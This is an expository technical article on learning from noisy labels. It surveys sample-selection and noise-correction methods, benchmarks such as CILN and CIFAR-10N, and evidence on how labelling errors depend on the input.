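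The CORES sample sieve, which Hao Cheng, Zhaowei Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, keeps an example if the loss for its recorded label is below the average loss over all possible labels. It does not need an estimate of the noise rate. If a network gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for "horse", the losses are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, with an average of 1.42. CORES would keep the image if its recorded label were "dog" and reject it if the label were "cat" or "horse". An extra term in the training loss encourages confident predictions, which spreads the losses further apart. A later version, CORES*, also trains on the rejected images without their labels.

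### When the wrong label is the easy one

Early in training, an example's loss mostly reflects how well its label agrees with the labels of similar images. A correct label can disagree with them, as when a photograph shows a rare breed of dog. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a strict threshold on the loss therefore discards many correct labels on hard examples, while a loose one lets in wrong labels. *Late Stopping* (2023) addresses this by training for longer and recording how many epochs each example takes before the network predicts its label consistently.

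The more serious problem is a wrong label that matches the labels of similar images. Suppose labellers call 60 of 100 blurred dogs "cat". The network's probability for "cat" settles at 0.6, so the wrong labels have a loss of 0.51 and the correct ones 0.92. The small-loss rule keeps the 60 wrong labels and discards the 40 correct ones. A network that has learned the noisy posterior η̃(x) has the lowest loss on the most common label at x. Selecting by loss can stop such a network from memorising rare errors, but it cannot correct the labels of inputs whose most common label is wrong.

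The rule can fail even where the most common label is right. Suppose only 30 of the 100 blurred dogs are labelled "cat", but a network early in training cannot distinguish the blurred dogs from 100 real cats. Of these 200 images, 130 are labelled "cat", so the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.65 for every image. The 30 wrong labels then have a loss of 0.43, and the 70 correct "dog" labels have a loss of 1.05. With plain training, the network might later learn to separate the two animals, but selection at this point removes the correctly labelled dogs it would need to do so.

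Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested how much damage such errors do. They gave 40% of CIFAR-10's images wrong labels using artificial instance-dependent noise, then sorted the 20,000 errors into five groups by how early a network learned them. For each group of 4,000, they trained a new network on those errors and the 30,000 correctly labelled images. About 12% of the labels in every training set were wrong, but accuracy was lowest with the errors that the first network had learned earliest.

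These early errors tend to resemble the wrong class. One is an image of an aeroplane above a large stretch of sea, labelled "ship". In a test with 20% noise, 54% of the errors learned early had network features closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class, compared with only 5% of the other errors.

Instance-dependent noise hurts some selection rules more than others. Yuan and colleagues kept 60% of the examples from data with 40% label noise. When they ranked examples by how early the network learned them, 4.6% of the selected labels were wrong under evenly spread noise and 12.5% under instance-dependent noise. When they ranked examples by loss instead, the figures were 10.4% and 11.1%.

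### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Early Cutting, uses a later version of the network to check the examples that an earlier version learned quickly. It removes an example if the later network has a high loss on its label, confidently predicts another class and would have nearly the same loss if the image changed slightly. The aeroplane labelled "ship" could be removed once the network has learned to recognise aeroplanes against any background. The table shows accuracies with 40% artificial instance-dependent noise.

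| Method | Trains on rejected images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 82.8% | 51.6% |
| Co-Teaching (2018) | no | 81.9% | 59.5% |
| Early Cutting (2025) | no | 90.8% | 69.9% |
| DivideMix (2020) | yes | 93.0% | 71.7% |
| CORES* (2021) | yes | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| RLM+ (2024) | yes | 94.8% | 72.8% |
| Early Cutting+ (2025) | yes | 95.5% | 75.4% |

Early Cutting+ performs best on both datasets, but training on the rejected images matters at least as much as the choice of selection rule. DivideMix, from 2020, beats the 2025 method when that method discards those images.

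Other recent methods use more than the loss at a single epoch. *ChronoSelect* (2025) uses a compressed history of each example's predictions throughout training. Sun and colleagues also consider the predictions for an image's nearest neighbours, and separate out images that belong to none of the classes. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from examples with small losses and adds any of their ten nearest neighbours that have the same label. It measures nearness with DINOv2 features.

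XMix is among the leaders in mid-2026, but its lead over ProMix, the 2023 method it builds on, depends on the noise. When 90% of CIFAR-10's labels were replaced at random, which leaves about 19% correct, XMix scored 95.9% and ProMix 93.4%. When 40% of labels were changed to those of similar classes, both scored 96.6%. Their scores were also within 0.1 points on the Worst labels of CIFAR-10N. On a set of web photographs with 50 classes, XMix scored 80.2%, behind the 2024 method CLIPCleaner at 81.6%.

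The 90% result also shows that a selection can be useful even when most of its labels are wrong. Only 34% of the labels that XMix selected were correct, compared with 45% for ProMix, but XMix found 96% of all the correct labels and ProMix found 44%. The errors left in XMix's selection were spread over nine wrong classes, so the correct label was still by far the most common. Such errors do little harm, as the immunity theorems predict. The same selection would be useless if most of its errors went to one class.

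A very clean subset can even be a disadvantage. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares three ways of choosing a subset of CIFAR-10 when 25% of labels are wrong. DivideMix's loss mixture gave the cleanest subset, with about 0.05% wrong labels, but the lowest accuracy, 77.4%. Another rule gave a subset with 7.2% wrong labels and reached 81.9%. The cleanest subset consists mostly of easy examples, which leave out much of what a classifier has to learn. The full DivideMix method, which also uses the images left out of the subset, reached 84.8%.

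A person can also check the labels that may be wrong. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, train a network on one set of videos and average its loss on each frame of another set over all stages of training. In surgical videos with deliberately mislabelled segments, a wrongly labelled frame had a higher average loss than a correctly labelled one 92% of the time. They recommend ranking frames by average loss to decide which labels to review, since unusual but correctly labelled footage can also have a high loss.

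### The CILN benchmark

Islam and colleagues' benchmark, CILN, gets its noisy labels from trained models that label damaged images. The four models for CIFAR-10 are two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP, which matches images to text. Fifteen kinds of damage at three levels of severity give 45 settings of 22,500 images each. Another 30 settings use handwritten digits, and 15 use census records with missing or altered values, bringing the total to 90. Noise rates range from 5.9% to 75%.

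To measure how much the noise varies within a class, Islam and colleagues average the models' label probabilities for each image, which gives a distribution pᵢ. They then compare it with the average distribution p̄ₖ for the image's true class k:

nth = (1/N) Σₖ Σ_{i in class k} ‖pᵢ − p̄ₖ‖²

The abbreviation nth stands for noise transition heterogeneity. Suppose one dog has a 0.9 probability of being labelled "dog" and 0.1 of being labelled "cat", and another has 0.5 for each. The class average is then 0.7 and 0.3. Each dog's squared distance from that average is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so nth is 0.08. Under class-conditional noise, nth is zero.

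nth was positive in all 45 CIFAR-10 settings. Among the settings used to train classifiers, it ranged from 0.07 for light frost to 0.22 for severe pixelation. It often rose with severity and then levelled off or fell, because heavy damage made the models' outputs similar for most images in a class.

A positive nth is weak evidence of realistic noise. A single model that always mislabels the same 20% of dogs as cats has an nth of 0.32, whether those dogs are the blurred ones or an arbitrary selection. The measure shows that error rates differ between images, but not whether the differences are related to difficulty.

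The comparison with human labels, which come from CIFAR-10H, also needs care. Islam and colleagues measure the distance from them using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. At about 10% noise, the distance was 0.13 to 0.15 for CILN and 0.18 for PL-IDN, the older benchmark of undamaged images. The gap was wider at about 48% noise, where the distances were 0.49 and 0.74, as given earlier.

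People label the CIFAR-10H photographs correctly about 95% of the time, so a set of labels with 47% wrong must be at least about 0.42 away from theirs. CILN's distance of 0.49 is close to that minimum. By the same reasoning, PL-IDN's distance should be at most about 0.48 + 0.05 = 0.53, but the reported distance is 0.74. The models behind that figure may have given probabilities much less certain than their answers, or the comparison may have used different images. Either would make CILN's advantage at high noise less meaningful.

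### How selection methods did on CILN

Islam and colleagues trained classifiers on the noisy CIFAR-10 labels, paired either with the damaged images or with the original clean ones. These are the accuracies with clean images, averaged over three runs:

| Source of errors | Labels wrong | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low noise | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
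| Frost, severity 1 | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, medium noise | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Snow, severity 3 | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high noise | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Low contrast, severity 5 | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Pixelation, severity 5 | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

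Co-Teaching beat plain training at low and medium noise on both benchmarks. At about 48% noise, it was 2.5 points ahead on PL-IDN but about 16 points behind on the two comparable CILN settings.

Islam and colleagues attribute the failure to attractor classes, whose labels are wrongly given to images from many other classes. With Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle to the images, the share of "frog" labels rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. With low contrast, the attractor was "cat", whose share rose by 19 points. The largest rise on PL-IDN at high noise was 8 points, for "truck".

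One proposed explanation is that a wrong label can fit a damaged image and so be easy to learn, as when a low-contrast image of a dog could pass for a black cat. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Co-Teaching did about as badly with Gaussian-noise labels when it trained on clean images, scoring 44.9%, compared with 44.7% when it trained on the damaged ones.

Class frequencies offer a simpler explanation. About 32% of the labels are "frog", and the other nine classes average 7.6% each. A network that has learned only these frequencies has a loss of −log 0.32 ≈ 1.14 on a "frog" label and about 2.58 on a typical other label. The small-loss rule would therefore start by selecting "frog" labels, three quarters of which are wrong, and training on them would lower their losses further. Methods that select within each class, such as Sun and colleagues', might avoid this, but Islam and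 colleagues did not test any.

The failure persists even when the original images are unambiguous. Islam and colleagues kept only images that all four models had classified correctly before the damage. Gaussian noise then made 45% of the labels wrong, and Co-Teaching scored 46.4% on these images, compared with 58.7% for plain training.

### How much weight these results can bear

DivideMix's results on CILN are hard to believe, so its scores there at high noise are poor evidence about the method. At 11% noise on PL-IDN it scored 69.2%, 15 points below plain training in the same tests. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured 95.0% for DivideMix on human labels with 9% errors. The smaller training set cannot explain the gap, since plain training did well on the same 22,500 images. Islam and colleagues do not report the network or the length of training,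 and DivideMix may need different settings.

The Co-Teaching results are more credible because the same implementation beat plain training at lower noise. Other experiments support these results, but less strongly. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Co-Teaching was about a point below plain training on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, but 8 points above it on CIFAR-100.

It is less clear that the failure would happen with human labels. CILN's labels come from models, and no people labelled the damaged images. Four networks may mistake speckled photographs for frogs far more consistently than people would. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a different group of models could produce different attractors. They trained classifiers only on CIFAR-10, so the digits and census records provide no evidence about learning methods.

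Defenders of selection can point to its results on human errors. On CIFAR-10N's Worst labels, 40% of which are wrong, Wei and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.7% for plain training, 83.3% for a later version of Co-Teaching and 92.6% for DivideMix. Human attractor classes also seem milder than those in CILN. In CIFAR-100N, which has 500 training images per class, people used the label "man" at least 750 times, one and a half times its true frequency. In CILN, the label "frog" appeared more than three times as often as actual frogs. Co-Teaching also beat plain training under mild frost, one of the CILN settings closest to human uncertainty.

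These methods do not all work well on human labels, however. On CIFAR-100N, DivideMix reached 71.1%, but CORES* scored 55.7%, almost the same as plain training's 55.5%. CIFAR images are also tiny photographs of everyday things, so they provide little evidence about blurred X-rays, where several experts could make the same mistake for the same visible reason and the small-loss rule would keep their wrong labels.

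## How strongly real labelling errors depend on the input

The five views differ first on how much error rates vary among inputs of the same class. Artificial noise cannot settle this factual question, because researchers decide in advance how much the noise depends on the input.

### Crowd workers' labels for CIFAR

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are especially useful because they give both a human label and a clean label for every training image. Wei and colleagues posted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three different workers labelled each set of ten images, and each worker had two minutes and a base payment of three cents per set. The 747 workers could also earn a bonus for doing more sets. The team rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, such as choosing the same class every time.

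The first, second and third labels for each image had error rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%. A majority vote, with a random choice where all three labels differed, lowered the rate to 9.03%. The Worst set contains a wrong label for every image that at least one of the three workers mislabelled, so 40.21% of its labels are wrong.

CIFAR-100N has one label per image. Workers first chose one of 20 broad groups, such as "fish" or "trees", and then a class within it, with an example picture of each. The final labels were wrong for 40.20% of the images and in the wrong group for 25.60%.

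Some of the variation comes from the workers rather than the images. Wei and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 images at random into ten batches of 5,000, so the batches should be about equally hard. Yet the error rate in the Worst set ranged from 30.4% to 59.4% across batches. They suspect that more people gave deliberately poor answers in the noisiest batch. Collection rules probably matter too. CIFAR-10H, where only about 5% of the labels are wrong, had no time limit and excluded people who did badly on easy images.

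### The test for dependence on the input

Wei and colleagues tested whether errors depend on an image's features as well as its class:

1. Train a network on the clean CIFAR-10 labels and use it to turn each image into a list of features.
2. Divide the images of each true class into five clusters with similar features, which gives 50 clusters.
3. In each cluster, count how often workers chose each label. These shares form a transition vector, which estimates one row of the noise matrix for that cluster.
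4. Generate synthetic class-conditional noise with the same average matrix as the human noise, and calculate its transition vectors in the same way.
5. Measure the squared distance between the human and synthetic vectors in each cluster. For comparison, measure the distance between two sets of synthetic vectors whose clusters differ slightly because of random changes to the images.
6. Repeat this ten times with different random changes, and use a t-test to compare the two sets of distances.

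If the human noise were class-conditional, the two sets of distances should be similar. The test gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. The p-value is probably too small, because the t-test treats the ten repetitions as independent even though they reuse the same human labels. Still, nine of the ten classes (all but "automobile") also gave a significant result when tested separately.

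Clusters average about 1,000 images, enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points in error rate, so a small p-value does not mean a large effect. The clusters also come from a network trained on clean labels, so someone with only noisy labels could not reproduce them. If a cluster contains both sharp and blurred images, the test averages over them and misses how errors depend on blur within that cluster.

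The same test on CIFAR-100N gave p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ overall, but the result was significant for only about half of the 100 classes when they were tested separately. Wei and colleagues conclude that the noise in the other classes can be treated as class-dependent. This conclusion is too strong because a CIFAR-100 cluster has only about 100 images. An error rate of 40% estimated from 100 labels has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, so the test could easily miss real differences.

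### How much error rates vary between images

The published error rates give a rough idea of how strongly errors depend on the image. If two workers label the same image independently and the image's error rate is e, both are wrong with probability e². Averaged over all images, this probability is the square of the mean error rate plus the variance of the error rates. With a mean of 17.7% and no variation, both workers would be wrong 3.1% of the time.

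The actual figure must be between 4.4% and 5.5%. This range follows from the error rates for the three single-label sets, majority voting (9.03%) and the Worst set (40.21%), together with the 60.27% of images on which all three workers agreed. The exact value depends on how often two mistaken workers chose the same wrong class. Subtracting 3.1% from these bounds and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 11 to 15 percentage points.

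This is a substantial spread around a mean of 17.7%, but part of it comes from differences between classes, which a single matrix can represent. For example, workers mixed up trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs. The spread within a class must therefore be smaller. For comparison, the standard deviation was 11.5 points in the earlier example of dogs with error rates from 0 to 0.4.

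### The cost in accuracy

Wei and colleagues also trained classifiers on the human labels and on synthetic class-conditional labels with the same average matrix. The gap between the two accuracies measures how much the errors' dependence on the input reduces a particular method's accuracy. ELR, one of the methods they tested, encourages a network's predictions to stay close to those it made early in training.

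| Method | Worst set, synthetic | Worst set, human | Gap, Worst set | Gap, single-worker sets | Gap, CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.69% | 77.69% | 9.00 | 4.5 to 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Forward correction | 86.87% | 79.79% | 7.08 | 4.3 to 4.9 | −0.14 |
| Co-Teaching+ | 85.89% | 83.26% | 2.63 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.61 |
| DivideMix | 93.55% | 92.56% | 0.99 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.65 |
| ELR | 81.94% | 83.58% | −1.64 | −1.0 to −0.5 | 1.05 |

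Wei and colleagues list a gap of 0.29 for DivideMix on the Worst set, but the accuracies they report differ by 0.99. The DivideMix entries in their table of gaps seem to be shifted by one column, since 0.29 is the gap for the third single-worker set.

The dependence matters a great deal for plain training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 92.9% with clean labels. Training on one synthetic label per image lowered it by about 2 points, and training on one human label per image lowered it by about 7, although the error rates and the average matrices were the same. With DivideMix, a strong selection method, the dependence lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, so someone who already uses such a method has little to gain from modelling it, at least on data like these.

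The Worst set exaggerates the effect. No single annotator produced it, and choosing its labels required knowing the clean ones. If workers mislabel an image with probability e, the Worst set mislabels it with probability 1 − (1 − e)³. This raises an error rate of 5% to 14%, and one of 40% to 78%. Any image that workers mislabel more than about 21% of the time is more likely than not to have a wrong label in the Worst set. The single-worker sets are a better guide to ordinary crowdsourcing, and on those sets the gap for plain training is 4.5 to 6 points.

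On CIFAR-100N, the gaps between synthetic and human noise nearly disappear. Plain training fell from 76.7% accuracy with clean labels to 56.7% with synthetic noise and 55.5% with human noise, so nearly all of the loss came from errors that a single matrix can describe. The remaining 1.2 points are about the size of the variation between runs. The gaps may be small because 100 narrow classes already capture much of what makes an image confusing. For "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the most common label in the class was wrong, which would harm a classifier even if every image in the class had the same error rate.

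### When the "error" is a second correct label

Some labels recorded as errors in CIFAR-100N correctly describe the image. Wei and colleagues found many photographs of a man holding a flatfish, with the clean label "flatfish" and the human label "man". They did not count such cases, but they expect them to be more common in datasets with more classes.

These labels depend strongly on the input, since workers presumably choose "man" only when the photograph shows one. A single matrix would give every flatfish image the same chance of being labelled "man", including images of the fish alone. A matrix for each input would describe the pattern better, but "man" would still count as an error even when the photograph shows a man. Part of the measured dependence may therefore come from the rule that each image has exactly one class.

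### Labels from the web

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested Clothing1M's web-scraped labels. Their test gives a size of effect as well as a p-value. Suppose 60% of hoodies have the label "hoodie" and 40% have "jacket". Under class-conditional noise, a photograph gives no information about which hoodies have the wrong label, so the best guess for every hoodie is "hoodie", and it is wrong 40% of the time. For a whole dataset, the lowest possible error in predicting the recorded labels is

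1 − Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the share of inputs in class i. Chen and colleagues estimated the class shares and the matrix from images with verified labels, which gave a minimum error of 38.17%. They then trained a network on half of the noisy images and used it to predict the recorded labels of the other half. Its error was only 16.05%.

They calculate that the probability of such a result under class-conditional noise is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This ignores the uncertainty in the estimated matrix, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. If about 38.5% of the labels are wrong, the network must have predicted more than half of the wrong labels. Some of this could be because shops use several similar photographs of one product with the same text. A random split would put some of these photographs in each half, and the network could recognise the product. Even so, this is the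 strongest evidence that errors in a widely used dataset depend on the input.

For *WebVision Database*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) collected 2.4 million images by searching Google and Flickr for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and labelled each image with the class they had searched for. Three workers checked 200 images per class. At least two workers accepted the label for 66% of the images, and none accepted it for about 20%. The number of acceptable images ranged from 24 of 200 for "lighter" to 199 for "tractor". A single matrix can represent such differences between classes, but only if every image belongs to one of them.

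Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, checked by hand three samples of 2,000 images from WebVision's first 50 classes. On average, 70.3% had correct labels, 5.3% belonged to another of the 50 classes, and 24.4% belonged to none of them. A noise matrix has one row for each true class, so it has no row for about four fifths of these errors, whether the matrix is shared or varies with the input. The share would probably be lower with all 1,000 classes, since some of these images may belong to one of the other 950. Clothing1M seems to be free of this problem, according to *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (2022).

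Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) controlled the amount of web noise in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. They collected 212,588 images from Google image search and had three to five workers judge whether each label was correct. They then replaced from 0% to 80% of the training images in two clean datasets with mislabelled web images. For comparison, they made versions of the datasets with symmetric noise at the same rates.

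Web noise usually lowered accuracy less than symmetric noise did. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes, plain training from scratch reached an average accuracy of 77.7% over the ten noise levels with web noise and 53.8% with symmetric noise. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, the averages were 64.9% and 58.3%. Networks already trained on ImageNet did slightly worse with web noise on Mini-ImageNet, at 81.6% against 82.3% with symmetric noise.

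The CIFAR-10N results, where human noise was more harmful than synthetic noise, don't necessarily contradict this, because they came from a different comparison. Wei and colleagues matched the average transition matrix of the two kinds of noise, so only the dependence on the input could differ. Jiang and colleagues compared web noise with evenly spread errors, and they replaced images instead of changing labels. Many of their wrong images came from outside the set of classes and resembled correct ones. A network probably learns more about the labelled car model from a photograph of a similar car than from one of a random car in another class.

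Web noise was also harder to correct. MentorMix, a method that favours examples with small losses and trains on mixtures of them, improved on plain training by 16.3 points with symmetric noise but only 2.4 with web noise, on Mini-ImageNet at 50% noise. With web noise, accuracy also dropped less after its peak during training, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn correct patterns before wrong ones with web noise, which would make a small loss a less reliable sign of a correct label.

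Later studies have added more web datasets but have mostly used them to compare methods. Sun and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on six real noisy datasets, including web photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. Without clean labels for the training images, accuracy on such data cannot show how much labelling errors vary within a class.

### Labels from language models

Language models also mislabel some classes more often than others. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) used Llama-3-70b to label SemEval, a dataset for classifying the relationship between two words in a sentence. The share of correct labels varied more between classes than under symmetric noise with a similar error rate. This rules out symmetric noise, but a single matrix for all inputs could still describe the errors.

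The prompt given to an LLM also affects its labelling errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studied finding names in text and giving each a type, such as person or place. Different prompts on the same dataset produced substantially different mixtures of errors, so a noise matrix estimated for one prompt may not suit another. A matrix of name types would also leave out most of the errors. In one set of labels for the OntoNotes dataset, only 9.3% of the errors were wrong types. The rest were missed names, invented names and names with the wrong start or end, in roughly equal shares.

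Ren argues that model-made errors follow local features of the input. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to produce wrong labels for linked items such as books, and applied the same error rates to several kinds of artificial noise. This controls how many labels are wrong, but to isolate the dependence on the input, the artificial noise would also need the same average matrix, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

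Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from those specific to the model. They consider labels on an ordered scale, such as essay scores, and have two people who did not help set the reference labels do the same task. If h is the share of items on which people make a certain kind of error and m is the model's share, they attribute

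m · h/(h + m)

to the task and the rest to the model. If people are one level off on 10% of essays and the model on 20%, the task accounts for 20% × 10/30 ≈ 6.7% and the model for 13.3%.

The formula uses only the totals, so it gives the same result whether people and the model err on the same essays or on entirely different ones. If their error rates are equal, it assigns half of the model's errors to the task. Comparing errors essay by essay would be more informative, because errors that depend on the input should occur on the same essays for both.

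### Separating the item from the annotator

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) compare errors item by item. They adapt a model that survey researchers and psychologists use for imperfect measurements. In the simplest version, the log-odds of an error depend on the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendency to err and temporary conditions such as tiredness. A fuller version also allows annotators to have different but stable ideas of the right answer, and some pairs of annotators to consistently accept each other's reasoning (relational alignment).

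They applied the model to VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people judged whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense.

If an error means disagreeing with the consensus label, errors depend more on the item than on the annotator or the round. The standard deviation of the log-odds of an error was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between the two rounds. A typical annotator had about an 18% chance of an error on a typical item. That chance was about 10% for an item one standard deviation easier and about 32% for one equally harder, while an annotator one standard deviation more or less reliable had a chance of about 14% or 23% on a typical item. These figures are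 close to a direct measurement of how strongly errors depend on the input, although the differences between items include differences between the three classes.

The odds of an error were also about nine times as high for ambiguous items. That figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. Once they accounted for ambiguity, text features such as sentence length and shared words explained almost nothing.

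The result reverses if an error is defined as a label that its own annotator later rejected. The standard deviation was then only 0.05 between items, but 1.19 between annotators. The odds of such an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Annotators apparently stood by their answers to these items even when others disagreed.

When annotators judged one another's labels, the difficulty of the item, the strictness of the judge and the pairing of the two people all mattered. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the idea of several valid interpretations better than that of a single truth. With four annotators, however, the estimates of how much people differ are very uncertain. They also acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training rather than a valid interpretation. Still, it seems clear that the same labels can show strong or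 negligible dependence on the input, depending on what counts as an error.

### The measurement that would settle it

The most direct way to measure this dependence would be to take real labels from single annotators and shuffle them among inputs with the same true class. Shuffling leaves the average noise matrix unchanged but breaks any link between an error and the particular input. Researchers would then train the same classifier on the original and the shuffled labels and compare accuracy on clean test data. The difference would be how much accuracy that method loses because errors depend on the input.

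Wei and colleagues' comparison comes close to this for small photographs of everyday objects. Nobody seems to have done it for medical images or for labels from language models, where the answer matters more. Experts would need to verify the class of every training input and accept every correct label, so that "man" does not count as an error for a photograph of a man with a flatfish. For web images, they would also need to set aside any that belong to none of the classes.

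Repeat labels would help explain the gap. Two independent labels per input are enough to estimate how much error rates vary within a class, using the share of inputs on which both labels are wrong. Anyone could do this now with the public CIFAR-10N labels. Islam and colleagues' heterogeneity measure has a similar purpose, but they calculated it for models rather than people.

To tell whether the dependence changes the best decision, researchers need to know the share of inputs whose most common label is wrong, which the variance alone does not show. Three labels per input are too few to measure this share well. Even with 25 labels, an image that 60% of people mislabel would have a correct majority about 15% of the time. A random sample of a few thousand inputs with 50 or more labels each would give a good estimate without relabelling the whole dataset.

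## Whether the true noise matrix would give a better classifier

To test whether a more accurate noise matrix leads to a more accurate classifier, researchers can generate the labelling errors themselves, so that they know the true matrix, and use that matrix in training. If correction still fails, estimating the matrix more accurately is not the main need.

### The test with the true matrix

Feng and colleagues ran this test in March 2026. They added artificial errors to the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained an 18-layer network with forward correction, which passes the network's predictions through a noise matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. They used the matrix that had generated the errors and left out the extra techniques often used with such methods. The standard run lasted 120 passes over the data, and the long run 800.

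With correction, accuracy peaked higher than without it, by a larger margin on CIFAR-100, and then fell. By the end of the long training run, the corrected network was no better than the uncorrected one. Feng and colleagues show this as curves and do not list the final accuracies. Inaccurate matrices, which researchers usually blame for the weak results of matrix methods, cannot be the reason here.

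There is less evidence about instance-dependent noise. Feng and colleagues' theory lets the noise matrix vary with the input, and they describe a version with 50 groups of images, each with its own random matrix. But they list noise rates only for symmetric noise and for errors between similar classes, and their tables contain no results for the grouped version. They also don't explain how they formed the groups. If they did so at random, a network could not tell the groups apart, and the noise would look class-conditional.

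### Three explanations

The first explanation compares what training would reach with unlimited data, which is the clean posterior with correction and the noisy posterior without it. The resulting decisions differ only where the most common noisy label is not the best prediction. If an input has probability δ(x) of not belonging to its most likely class, correcting the decision there raises accuracy by at least 1 − 2δ(x), when that is positive. For input a from the first section, δ is 0.4 and the gain is 0.2. Feng and colleagues argue that a network comes close to this ideal state early in training, which would explain the peak. Symmetric noise never changes the best decision as long as the correct label remains the most common, so an early lead under symmetric noise must have another cause.

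The other end state is a network that has fitted every training label separately. For an image with recorded label j, the forward-corrected loss is

−log Σₖ Tₖⱼ(x) pₖ

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k. The sum is a weighted average of the entries in column j of the matrix, so it is largest when the network puts all its probability on the class with the largest entry. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the "negative" column contains 0.3 for true positives and 0.9 for true negatives. The loss on any image labelled negative is therefore lowest when the network is certain that the image is negative, which is also where uncorrected training ends. The same happens in every two-class problem with ρ₊ + ρ₋ below 1.

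With more classes, the largest entry in a column can belong to a different class. Feng and colleagues give this example:

| True class | Labelled "bird" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

A network that minimises the corrected loss on each image predicts "bird" for images labelled "bird" or "dog", and "dog" for images labelled "cat". It never predicts "cat". If the classes are equally common and no image is ambiguous, its predictions are correct for 43% of the training images, compared with 41% for the recorded labels.

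Feng and colleagues' proof that the two methods end up about equally accurate covers only symmetric noise. It also assumes that the training set contains every possible input once, so it describes memorised images better than new ones.

The second explanation concerns the path between these states. Without correction, an image labelled negative pulls the network's probability for "negative" towards 1. Forward correction replaces that target with

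qₖ = Tₖⱼ(x) pₖ / Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) pᵢ

which is the probability of class k given the recorded label j and the network's current prediction. If the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.2, the target is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43. The pull is then 0.23 instead of 0.8. But the target moves as the network approaches it. At 0.43 it is 0.69, and at 0.69 it is 0.87. Correction slows memorisation without stopping it.

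Early in training, other images counteract this pull. Suppose the network cannot yet tell apart 100 images that are all certainly positive, 70 of them labelled positive and 30 negative. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, the target for that probability is 0.97 for the images labelled positive and 0.57 for those labelled negative. The average is 0.85, so the predictions for all 100 images move towards the right answer. Once the network can separate the images, each of the 30 wrong labels pulls the prediction for its own image towards "negative". The gradient also nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain of any class. Feng and colleagues argue that a network can therefore get stuck on a recorded label even where the matrix favours another class.

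The third explanation is that noise removes information. If an image is equally likely to be positive or negative, a clean label provides one bit of information about its class. A label with a 30% chance of being flipped provides about 0.12 bits, and knowing the flip rate does not recover the rest. This loss affects every method that uses the same labels, so it explains why learning from noisy labels is hard but not why correction in particular does badly.

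### Right on average, wrong on the training set

Backward correction has a stronger guarantee in theory, since its average loss over the noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu notes that the proof assumes the prediction does not depend on the recorded label once the true class is fixed. A network that memorises its labels violates this assumption, a problem Liu calls the memorization paradox.

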